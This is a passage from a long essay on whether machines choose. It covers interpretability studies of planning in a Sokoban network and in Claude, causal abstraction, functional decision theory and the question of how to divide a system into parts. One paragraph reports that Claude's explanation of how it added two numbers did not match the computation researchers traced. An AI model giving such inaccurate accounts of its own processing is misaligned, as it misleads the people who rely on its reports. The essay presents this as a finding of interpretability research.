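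The network builds a path one square at a time, extending it forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The connections that extend the path encode where a push in each direction moves a box, so they form part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative values. When a path runs into a wall, these values spread back along the path and erase it.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first both paths were about equally active. The channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the slightly stronger path soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active, which shows that these connections select between them. The connections slightly favour down over right, which breaks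 ties.

Another of their experiments resembles changing V_L in the cart. In a level where a path ran into a wall, they changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones without changing the network's view of the board. The path no longer faded, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the change on cases from 512 levels where part of a path had faded next to a negative value. The change kept that part from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves far ahead, and in 48.9% for channels that store the next few moves. So a false prediction that a route is clear can keep the route in the plan, just as a false V_L would send the cart into the obstacle.

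The network usually takes the shortest path, but it does not compare the paths by length. The researchers started it with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It picked the longer path, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left the long path three squares short and the short one two, it picked the short one. In normal play, shorter paths usually reach the target first, so picking the first to arrive gives nearly the same results as comparing lengths.

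This network meets McCarthy's criterion in a modest form. It represents more than one route, computes whether each reaches the target, and selects the stronger one. Each move carried a small penalty in training, but the activations do not record the total penalty for each route, so the network would not satisfy someone who requires an explicit value for every outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They found the same kinds of channels and the same suppression in four other networks of the same design, which they trained separately.

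### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word (or part of a word) at a time, but they can settle on a later word in advance. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment from March 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic watched its model Claude write a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, activations for the word "rabbit" were already present, and Claude then wrote a second line ending with that word.

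The researchers then changed the plan by suppressing "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the inserted word. The planned word also shaped the earlier words in the line, which led up to it.

"Habit" seems to have been available as a second candidate, so the model may have represented two options. But it could have ranked them by how well they rhymed or how common they were. These interventions don't show that it predicted the line each word would lead to and compared the lines. There is good evidence for a stored plan, but the evidence for weighing alternatives is much weaker than in Sokoban.

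Other models may not use such plans even when a probe can find them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested language models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe at the end of the first line could read information about the coming rhyme, and the signal grew stronger in larger models. But when they patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

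Asking a model how it reached an answer does not replace these experiments. The Anthropic researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One set of activations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of single-digit sums. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's report that it considered two options and took the better one may be equally wrong.

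Anthropic's later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how its activations affect later outputs, averaged across many contexts. This could help locate options that a model is considering. However, a model can have two concepts ready for use without comparing what would follow from each. To show a comparison, researchers would have to change the expected result of one option and find that the model switched to the other.

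### How much work the translation does

Each of these studies translates activations into words such as "path", "move" or "rhyme". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of when such a translation is accurate. Suppose we claim that a network carries out the chooser's algorithm, with variables for the sensor's reading, the two predictions and the output. To test this, we need a map from the network's activations to values of these variables. The claim passes if intervening on the activations has the same effect, under the map, as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm's variables. For example, if we change the activations so that the map gives V_L = 1 and V_R = 0, the network should output L, because the algorithm does so under do(V_L = 1, V_R = 0).

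The result depends on which maps we allow. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. We would then learn nothing about a network from its passing the test. Most researchers avoid this by using linear maps, but they are then assuming that networks store information linearly, which is not part of the definition of causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

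The cart with the lookup table shows the problem on a small scale. We could translate its output L as "V_L = 1, V_R = 0" and its output R as the reverse. Each time we forced the table's output to change, the cart would behave as if we had changed its predictions. A stricter test would require V_L and V_R to correspond to different parts, so that we could set both to 1. The lookup table would fail this test because it has only one output to change. But a large network has so many activations that there are far more ways for a complicated map to produce a match.

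This objection is stronger against some studies than others. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues read individual channels almost directly, and the connections between the channels work as they should if the translation is right. The linear probes of Bush and colleagues are also simple, with 160 learned numbers each, but even simple probes can detect activations that correlate with a plan without affecting it. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect the player by changing the path channels, they succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for an earlier method based on probes.

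### Spare parts and unnatural states

Redundancy can hide a part's effect on the outcome. In the cart with three choosers and a majority vote, someone who changed the choosers one at a time might conclude that none of them affects the lane. The Sokoban network has 20 channels for pushing boxes in four directions, partly because this lets plans spread across the board faster. In the chess network, Cruz's probes found information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had little effect. The network may not use this information, or it may hold copies elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that a good first move is still good when the opponent's best reply is removed, so the network's choice doesn't change.

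Interventions can also put a network into states that no real input would produce. After patching, the chess network may have activations for one square from a board with an extra pawn and activations for the other squares from a board without it. Steering can push activations well outside their usual range. In another experiment on Claude, the Anthropic researchers replaced the model's activations for "opposite" with those for "synonym", and had to make the "synonym" activations six times as strong as normal. An effect at that strength shows that the activations can change the output, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary run. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels, they tried to limit this problem by letting the network recompute each channel from the current board instead of leaving it at zero.

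The choice of test cases also limits the results. Jenner and colleagues picked hard tactical puzzles, and do not claim that the chess network looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the collection they started from. The signs of look-ahead were weaker in the puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

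## Is the thing chosen an act, a circuit or the output of a computation?

The cart's chooser compares the two lanes by supposing that its output signal is different. It could instead suppose that its circuitry is different, or that the calculation its circuitry carries out has a different result. A causal diagram doesn't identify any of these as the agent's choice.

Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, described three variables that a could/would/should agent might treat as its choice:

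| What the agent treats as its choice | Its alternatives | What it cuts | What varies with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| its physical act | other acts | arrows into the act, including the one from its own circuitry | effects of the act |
| the circuitry between its senses and its outputs | other circuits it might have had | arrows into the circuitry, such as one from its designer | physical effects of the circuitry, including the act |
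| the output of the abstract computation that the circuitry carries out | other outputs of that computation | any arrows into the output | everything that depends on that output, in any machine |

For the ordinary cart, it makes no difference whether the thing chosen is the act, the circuit or the output of the computation. With the obstacle on the left, the cart arrives if the signal is R, if the circuitry is the kind that produces R, or if the calculation comes out as R. The distinction can matter only when the circuitry or the calculation affects the outcome other than through the act, for example because somebody has predicted the act.

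### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent can see $1,000 in box A but cannot see into box B. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

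In all three diagrams, the payoff depends on the act and on the contents of box B, and those contents depend on the prediction. An agent that treats its act as its choice cuts the arrow into the act, so nothing connects the act to the prediction. If p is the probability that box B is full, the expected payoffs are:

only B: 1,000,000p

both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent usually finds box B empty.

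If the agent treats its circuitry as its choice, one arrow runs from the circuitry to the act and another runs from the circuitry to the prediction, because the predictor has scanned the agent's brain. If it treats the output of its computation as its choice, arrows run from that output to the act and to the prediction, because the predictor has worked out what the computation will give. In both diagrams, the prediction changes with the choice:

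only B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Both agents take only box B, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates how this differs from the mistake of lighting the cart's lamp to clear the left lane. A lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, so an agent that judges acts only as evidence refuses to smoke. An agent that intervenes on the output of its computation smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on that output. The prediction does depend on it, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

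Not every predictor works this way. A commenter on Salamon's post imagined one that looks only at a dot on the agent's forehead. The dot is red on people with a disorder that makes them take one box and blue on everyone else. Changing the output of a healthy agent's computation would not change the dot, so all three kinds of agent should take both boxes. The commenter suspected that people who favour taking both boxes often have a predictor like this in mind.

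### The same computation in another machine

To separate the circuitry from the output of the computation, Salamon uses a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents in separate rooms each decide whether to cooperate or defect. With the amounts that Yudkowsky and Soares use, one agent's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

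Suppose neither agent can examine the other, but both run the same computation. An agent that treats its circuitry as its choice defects, because different circuitry in its own room would have no physical effect on the other agent, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. An agent that treats the output of its computation as its choice cooperates, because it compares "cooperate" in both rooms, worth $1,000,000, with "defect" in both rooms, worth $1,000.

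The agent needn't be sure that the other player runs the same computation. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that if it doesn't, the other player's move is unrelated to the agent's. Then the expected payoff from cooperating is 1,000,000r − 1,000 dollars higher than from defecting, so the agent cooperates if r is above 1 in 1,000. Between people, r may still be very low. One commenter on Salamon's post pointed out that most people who study the dilemma learn to defect, while those who cooperate by instinct act from honour, which is a different computation.

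Treating the output of the computation as the choice greatly extends what an agent controls. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, observes that every program that calls a decision program with the same input receives the same output, which then affects what those programs do next. Suppose a second cart, a mile away, runs the chooser's code and also has an obstacle on its left, and a dispatcher ran the code this morning to predict the lane. If we cut at the first chooser's output line, as McCarthy and Hayes would, the first cart can go left while the second goes right and the dispatcher's prediction is wrong. If we set the output of the computation, both carts and the prediction change together. The first chooser then controls whether both carts go right, but it can no longer make them take different lanes. Through its own signal alone, it could prevent both carts from going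 right but could not guarantee that they would.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into a general theory of rational choice, called functional decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, treats the act as the choice. Write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, and f for its decision function, which gives an act for each thing it might observe. With slightly simplified notation, the two theories recommend:

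causal: the act a with the highest expected V given do(act = a) and x

functional: the act a with the highest expected V given do(f(x) = a)

When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between them subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe would both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their builders had never been in contact. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator displays. But if two calculators merely happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this sense, because one would still be pink if the other had been green.

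### Supposing an impossible output

The output of a fixed function for a fixed input is a mathematical fact. If the chooser's function gives R for the reading L, supposing that it gives L is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. A technician can set the cart's signal to L, which breaks the chooser's rule but leaves every other equation true. We cannot isolate a false sum in the same way. Since 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the false sum implies that 7336 = 3159. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and every other false equation follows.

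In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) argues that the theory fails if it has agents reason from impossible suppositions as mathematicians do. If the function does not in fact recommend taking both boxes, then supposing that it does would imply that box B is both empty and full. Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs for other problems stay the same when we suppose a different output for one problem. If they don't, an agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

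Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback. They give the agent a diagram that shows what depends on the function's output, which avoids the need to define a general rule. The agent can set the output and follow the arrows, as in a causal diagram. Experiments can reveal causal arrows, but nobody has a comparable method for finding the arrows in this kind of diagram.

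They also argue that causal decision theorists have the same problem, because a deterministic agent in a given state can perform only one act. This is only partly right. Both theories require the agent to suppose something that its state and rules exclude, so determinism alone gives no reason to say that the agent chooses an act rather than the output of a computation. However, someone could change the act by interfering with the machine, whereas nobody could change what a sum equals.

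Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, suggests that most agents can avoid the impossible supposition that a particular function had a different output. They can instead suppose that "my decision algorithm", whichever one that is, recommended something else. That could be true, because the agent might have used a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that this is arguably enough to get the usual recommendations, including taking one box. It suits human beings, who rarely know what algorithm they follow. But an artificial agent might read its own source code and be certain which function it runs, and it would then have to make the impossible supposition.

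For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a shift in what the agent's words mean, so nobody has to imagine a world where mathematics is different. Some reinterpretations are more reasonable than others, but Kocurek has no general rule for choosing among them.

### Controlling a fixed program

A program can sometimes reason about its own output without a diagram. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the whole situation is a program with no inputs. It calls a program named agent, which returns 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both:

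world() = 1,000 if agent() = 2, and 1,000,000 otherwise.

The code already determines what world() returns, so there seems to be nothing left to control. But the agent cannot usually prove in advance that agent() = 1, although it can make the statement true by returning 1. It therefore looks for proofs of conditionals:

if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000

if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000

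The agent returns 1 if it proves both conditionals. The second conditional's condition is then false, so in standard logic the conditional is true whatever payoff it mentions. The agent can still use the pair to decide because it doesn't know in advance which condition will be false.

Nesov also lets the predictor use a second program that looks nothing like the agent's code but returns the same result. If the agent considered only the places where its own code appears in the world program, it would miss its effect on the prediction. So the agent has to work out what depends on its decision instead of relying on a marked control variable.

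Nesov built on work by Vladimir Slepnev, who had found what he called a workable concept of "could" for deterministic programs. Slepnev warned in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that the concept applies only to an agent's suppositions about itself, and that an agent reasoning about another agent this way would fail.

It can fail even for the agent itself, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note and keeps whichever it takes. It searches for proofs about what each act would bring and acts on the first pair of conditionals it proves. Suppose it begins by looking for a proof of this misleading pair, which we can call M:

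if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

The agent can reason about its own code as follows:

1. If I find a proof of M, I will take the $5, since M gives it the higher payoff.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of M will be true.
3. I will not take the $10, so the second half will have a false condition and will also be true.
4. So if M is provable, M is true.

Löb's theorem states that a formal system which proves "if M is provable, then M" also proves M. If the agent searches long enough, it therefore finds a proof of M and takes the $5. The agent has made no logical error, but the conditional about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, so it can't be used to work out what would have happened if it had.

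A comment on Nesov's post describes a repair, sometimes called the chicken rule, in which the agent immediately performs any act it proves it will not perform. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 brings $10, so a proof of M would also let it prove that it will not take the $10. It would then take the $10, which breaks the first step of the argument for M. If the proof system proves only truths, the agent can never prove that it will not perform an available act.

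The repair works for small programs whose consequences the agent can prove, but few real situations are like that. With a causal diagram, we avoid the problem by replacing the chooser's rule. We can then work out what follows from do(C = L) without reasoning from a false statement about what the original rule gives.

### When are two computations the same?

A calculator's circuits cause its display to change, but it is much less clear whether addition causes anything. One commenter on Salamon's post compared the "platonic computation" in her third diagram to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released when things burned. Another argued that we can compare the processes in two heads directly, just as we can call two plants similar without appealing to an abstract plant that makes them similar.

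Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether abstract functions exist. They use the function to simplify the explanation, and say one could instead describe the decision-makers as depending on each other. An agent that follows their theory does not believe that its act sends a signal back to the predictor.

We can also interpret setting the output physically, as setting every machine that runs the computation at once. In the cart example, a team of technicians could feed L into the output lines of both carts and the dispatcher's computer. This doesn't assume any false mathematics, and an experiment could show what would follow. But it doesn't show that the first chooser could cause the joint change, since its signal reaches only its own wheels and lamp.

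The technicians would also need to know which machines to include. If computing the same function is enough, they would have to include the cart with the lookup table, and the chooser would control the lane taken by a machine that compares nothing. If we also require the same steps, we exclude the table, but we also exclude a predictor who reaches the right answer by a shortcut. This would be a serious loss, because the argument for taking one box was supposed to apply to any predictor who tracks the agent's reasoning accurately, however she does it.

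*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes giving an agent a "Correlator", a module that looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, that two programs are similar in structure and give the same result. The test is well defined, but it misses any match whose proof exceeds that length, and no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always agree. The Correlator also needs source code, which human opponents cannot supply.

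### The case for choosing the act

Causal decision theorists argue that box B is already full or empty when the agent decides, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way. Yudkowsky and Soares object to holding the prediction fixed while the act changes. If we instead hold fixed the link between the prediction and the decision function, taking only box B is better. The causal theorists' argument therefore assumes their choice of where to cut the causal diagram and gives it no independent support.

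The causal theorist's position is more intuitive when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see $1,000,000 in box B. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, because the predictor filled the box only after working out what the agent's decision function would output on seeing it full. The theory also recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer who threatens only agents she expects to pay. If paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, it recommends refusing as long as the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those who would refuse. Schwarz finds this absurd for an agent who has already been threatened.

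Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory on the grounds that agents who follow it tend to find full boxes and receive few threats. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we compare, because among those who have already received a threat, the ones who pay do better. He accepts that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses to pay, but denies that this makes refusing rational. An engineer could also build an agent that still chooses between acts but cares about more than money, such as one too proud to give in to blackmail.

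The causal theorist can distinguish the engineer's decision from the machine's because writing the program happens before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the machine's later behaviour. An engineer who treats their own act as the choice would therefore write a program that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares object to causal decision theory because its followers would replace their own way of deciding if they could do so before the prediction. But the engineer has an option that the finished machine lacks, so giving them different advice is not obviously inconsistent.

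Schwarz also constructs a case in which following functional decision theory leads to a worse life. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory advised against having children, the father would probably have had none, and this person would not exist. They value existing even in misery, so the theory recommends having children. An agent that treats the act itself as what it chooses would take its own birth as settled and stay childless.

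Choosing by acts has a corresponding problem when a predictor wants to match the agent's move. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also discusses a story in which Death will come for a man tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he treats Death's location as independent of his act, then whichever city he expects to choose, the other looks better.

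The philosopher James Joyce proposes that the man settle on a state of mind in which both acts look equally good, which here means giving staying a probability of 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by supposing that the man can buy a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide, Death cannot predict him and he has a 50% chance of survival. He turns it down because he calculates that he already has about that chance without it, even though he knows that Death will find him wherever he decides to go. An agent that treats the output of its computation as its choice would buy the coin.

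## Does the answer depend on how the diagram is drawn?

We have to divide the cart into a chooser, a relay and other parts before we can ask what the chooser controls, and someone who divided it differently might get a different answer. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated the problem with two Martians watching the people in a room. The first divides the scene into individual people, as we would, while the second treats all the heads as one part and all the bodies as another. They also mentioned a creature "from momentum space", which would divide the scene into the wave-like patterns that add up to the distribution of matter in the room.

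The first Martian can point out that each person's head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. This is clearest after the meeting, when the heads stop interacting with one another but continue to interact with their bodies. McCarthy and Hayes thought this was an objective reason to prefer the division into people, and tried to turn it into a mathematical argument.

### Counting the machines that split

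Suppose a machine has no inputs and k possible states. We write each state in a different cell of a grid with m rows and n columns. The grid describes the machine as two parts, one with a state for each row and the other with a state for each column. Each part's next state may depend on the other part's current state, so the parts may have to exchange many different signals. If two signals always have the same effect on the part that receives them, we count them as one. This leaves r signals in one direction and s in the other.

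McCarthy and Hayes argued that only a few machines have a split where r and s are small compared with m and n. They thought it would be very unusual for a machine with one such split to have another that was not just a relabelling of the first. They concluded that our customary division of the world into people and things very probably has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

They did not finish the count, which they considered not worth working out in detail, but a simple case is easy to check. Take a machine with 400 states and ask whether it splits into two parts with 20 states each and two signals in each direction. There are 400⁴⁰⁰ possible machines, since each of the 400 states can lead to any of the 400. A part's next state depends on its own state and the signal it receives, so its rule has 40 entries with 20 possible values each. Another 20 entries determine which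 of its two signals it sends. The number of possible pairs of parts is therefore

(20⁴⁰ × 2²⁰)² ≈ 10¹¹⁶.

There are 400! ways to fill the grid, so the fraction of machines that split in this way is at most about

400! × 10¹¹⁶ / 400⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶.

This supports the first step of the argument, provided the grid has few spare cells. As printed, the paper requires m and n each to be at least k, which may be a mistake for mn ≥ k. If m and n were both that large, each part could keep a complete copy of the machine and would need no signals, so every machine would split.

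The step to uniqueness is weaker. Even if few machines have a split of this kind, those that do may often have several, because the structure that allows one may allow others. Take two counters that advance by one at every tick and go back to 0 after 19. They exchange no signals. We could also divide the machine into the first counter and the difference between the two (modulo 20), which never changes, and these parts exchange no signals either. Now suppose someone moves the first counter forward by one. On the first division, the second counter is unaffected, but on the other, the difference is unaffected, so the second counter must move forward too. If the counters are in separate boxes, pushing one will show which answer is right, but the list of states and next states does not contain this information.

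In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) ask a similar question about quantum systems, which is whether a system's energy levels alone determine how to divide it into parts that interact only in small groups. They argue that a random system usually has no such division, and that a system with one almost always has only one. But their proof of uniqueness assumes that at least one system with a unique division exists, and they found an example numerically only among small systems of a restricted kind. They also describe an exception, a row of spins that each interact only with their neighbours. We can describe the same row using other quantities, such as whether two neighbouring spins agree, which also interact only with their neighbours.

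Later papers challenge both steps. Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, argues that any method based on energy levels alone would yield infinitely many divisions. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) reports that systems with only pairwise interactions can reproduce random energy levels almost exactly, so suitable divisions may be less rare than the first step suggests. McCarthy and Hayes were probably right to prefer people to heads and bodies, but their argument does not show that a machine can have only one good division.

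### How a decision label moves

People who agree on the parts of a machine may still include different ones in their diagrams. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects their test for agents, because a variable counts as a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. Their example is a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a factory then builds.

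| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If the temperature scale changed, the designer would draw a different blueprint. Someone who leaves the blueprint out of the diagram sees only that a different thermometer gets built, and so labels the thermometer a decision. The first two diagrams are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism variable means something different in each. In the first it stands for how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer, and in the second it covers everything that determines which thermometer the factory builds. In general, if we leave out a decision, we label its effects as decisions instead, and if we leave out a utility, we label its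 causes as utilities instead.

The same thing happens in the cart. If we leave the chooser's output out of the diagram, the relay's rule relates its signal to the sensor's reading. This rule changes when someone reverses the steering and informs the chooser, so the algorithms label the relay's signal a decision. If we put the chooser's output back, the relay again only copies it, and its signal loses the label.

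The cart contains a decision when we draw the chooser as one variable, but not when we add its two predictions, V_L and V_R, to the diagram. With the predictions included, reversing the steering changes the rules that produce them. The output still follows the higher prediction, so its rule stays the same and it is not a decision. The predictions are not decisions either, because the chooser would revise them even if they had no effect on its output.

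Kenton and colleagues warn that a diagram's level of detail may affect whether their method finds an agent. If we draw the cart's predicting and comparing as separate steps, neither passes the test alone. This need not mean that the cart doesn't choose, because the choice consists of both steps together. In the cart with the lookup table, by contrast, we don't find a decision at any level of detail unless we include the programmer.

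### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. They define a frame as a set of commitments about what counts as the system, its actions, its goals and its adaptation. They define agency by four conditions and argue that we cannot check any of them without such a commitment.

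- **Boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings. But if a person uses a stick, we could treat the stick as part of the person or part of the environment. In a learning program built on a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which we pick.
- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. To make this distinction in general we need a causal model, and Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' admission that the result depends on the choice of variables.
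- **Goals.** We can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour at all, because it makes every action equally good. To exclude such goals we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change of policy counts.

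Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. Their examples show that two reasonable frames can disagree about a system, but not that all frames are equally reasonable or that every object is an agent in some reasonable frame. The paper offers a philosophical argument, not a proof, and leaves the formal definition of a frame and the rules for choosing one to later work. It mentions one candidate rule, Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when this is useful. It also notes that behaviour doesn't determine a system's reward "without intervention", so experiments such as reversing the cart's steering may rule out some goals that observation alone allows.

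Others accept that descriptions are relative but deny that they are arbitrary. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a choice of variables and time horizons, and compares systems only when these choices match. Similarly, Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, holds that once we have chosen how detailed the variables are, a causal relation must remain stable across a range of interventions and background conditions, and our choice of variables cannot guarantee that it will.

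### Can a rock run the chooser's program?

An older argument suggests that we could find any program we like in any object. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered an ordinary object, such as a rock, over seven minutes. Its exact physical state is never the same twice. If we call its states in the odd minutes A and those in the even minutes B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, like a machine that alternates between two states. By the same method, we could label the rock's state in one minute "the sensor reads L", in the next "left fails and right arrives", and in the third "output R", and the rock would then have run the chooser's program.

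Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that running a program requires more than going through the right sequence of states once. The machine must go from A to B reliably, even if conditions are slightly different. It must also have physical states for all of the program's states, including those that did not come up in this run, and these must lead to the right next states. Putnam's labels give no reason to think that the rock meets either requirement.

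Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With suitable labels, the clock and the dial can meet both requirements for any program without inputs. Programs with inputs are harder to imitate, and a rock does not run the chooser's program because its states do not change in the right way when we move the obstacle. But a machine with a dial and a complete record of its inputs can still meet both requirements. For example, suppose a program tests whether numbers are prime but outputs zero whatever it finds. A machine that always outputs zero would count as running this program if it also had a dial and such a record. The record is in a different state for every history of inputs, so we can label each state with the stage the prime-testing program would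 have reached.

The cart with the lookup table could pass in the same way if we added a memory that stores the sensor's reading, and labeled a stored L "left fails, right arrives" and a stored R "left arrives, right fails". If we then moved the obstacle to the other side, the label in memory would change to the correct one and the table would give the correct output.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires a program's state to consist of several components, each in its own region of the machine, and the program's rules to hold for every combination of the components' values. The chooser meets these requirements. The memory beside the lookup table does not, because it holds only one reading and an engineer cannot set two predictions separately. The engineer could add two separate memories and wire them to the output, but that would be building a different machine rather than redescribing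 the old one.

A machine could still imitate the components if each recorded the complete state of all the others. With three components, such a machine would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so this is only a theoretical worry. The requirement may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory, so a component need not stay in one region.

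In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by arguing for a more modest result than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states that a program goes through in a particular run. This may matter for theories on which such a sequence is enough for a mind. But a record of one run does not show whether the chooser's output depended on its predictions.

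### Velocity and the limits of relabelling

If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train moving at 100 km/h, their speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and we can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed. The thermometer example is similar. We can work out where the decision label will move when someone leaves out a variable, and people who draw different diagrams can still agree about what every experiment would show. However, Abel and colleagues have not yet given rules for converting a verdict from one of their frames to another.

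Chalmers also accepts a harmless kind of relativity. One computer can run several programs at once, and we can describe it as running whichever one interests us, but whether it runs a given program doesn't depend on us. Shagrir argues that current theories of implementation still allow one system to run different complex programs simultaneously. Relativity would be harmful if we could find a chooser in anything by picking suitable labels, as Putnam's method allows.

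Several constraints on parts and variables make this much harder:

| Constraint | A description it excludes |
|---|---|
| The parts exchange few signals | a boundary through the middle of the chooser's circuitry, with many wires crossing it |
| The boundaries are stable | all the heads as one part, which no longer interact after the meeting |
| Someone could intervene on each variable | the wave-like patterns of momentum space, since changing one means moving matter all over the room |
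| The parts can vary independently | the memory beside the lookup table as two separate predictions |

Kenton and colleagues recommend similar rules. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. These rules also apply to mechanism variables, so we have to say what would count as changing a rock's policy before we ask whether the rock would adapt.

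These constraints still allow more than one diagram of the cart. We can draw the chooser as one variable or several. We can also leave out its output, in which case the relay's signal counts as a decision in the diagram. Adding variables between the sensor and the relay then shows that the relay only copies its input.

If the chooser is a program on an ordinary computer, a stable physical boundary may be hard to find. The same memory chip might hold V_L at one moment and part of a photograph the next. The boundary is easier to find in the program's variables, which keep their roles wherever the computer stores them. A programmer can therefore test the predictions in those variables by pausing the program just after it makes them and swapping their values.

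## Does a deterministic machine have real alternatives?

The cart takes the other lane if a programmer swaps the chooser's two predictions, but if nobody interferes, the obstacle and the rules leave it only one lane. Incompatibilists think the second fact is the one that matters. Their best-known argument is the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen worked out in detail. He argued that if the past and the laws of nature together fix an act, and neither is up to us, then the act is not up to us.

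N(p) means "p is true, and nobody has any choice about it". The argument uses two rules of inference. If p is logically necessary, then N(p). If N(p) and N(if p, then q), then N(q).

1. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws together logically entail the act.
2. So N(if the past is as it was, then if the laws hold, the act occurs), by the first rule.
3. N(the past is as it was).
4. So N(if the laws hold, the act occurs), by the second rule.
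5. N(the laws hold).
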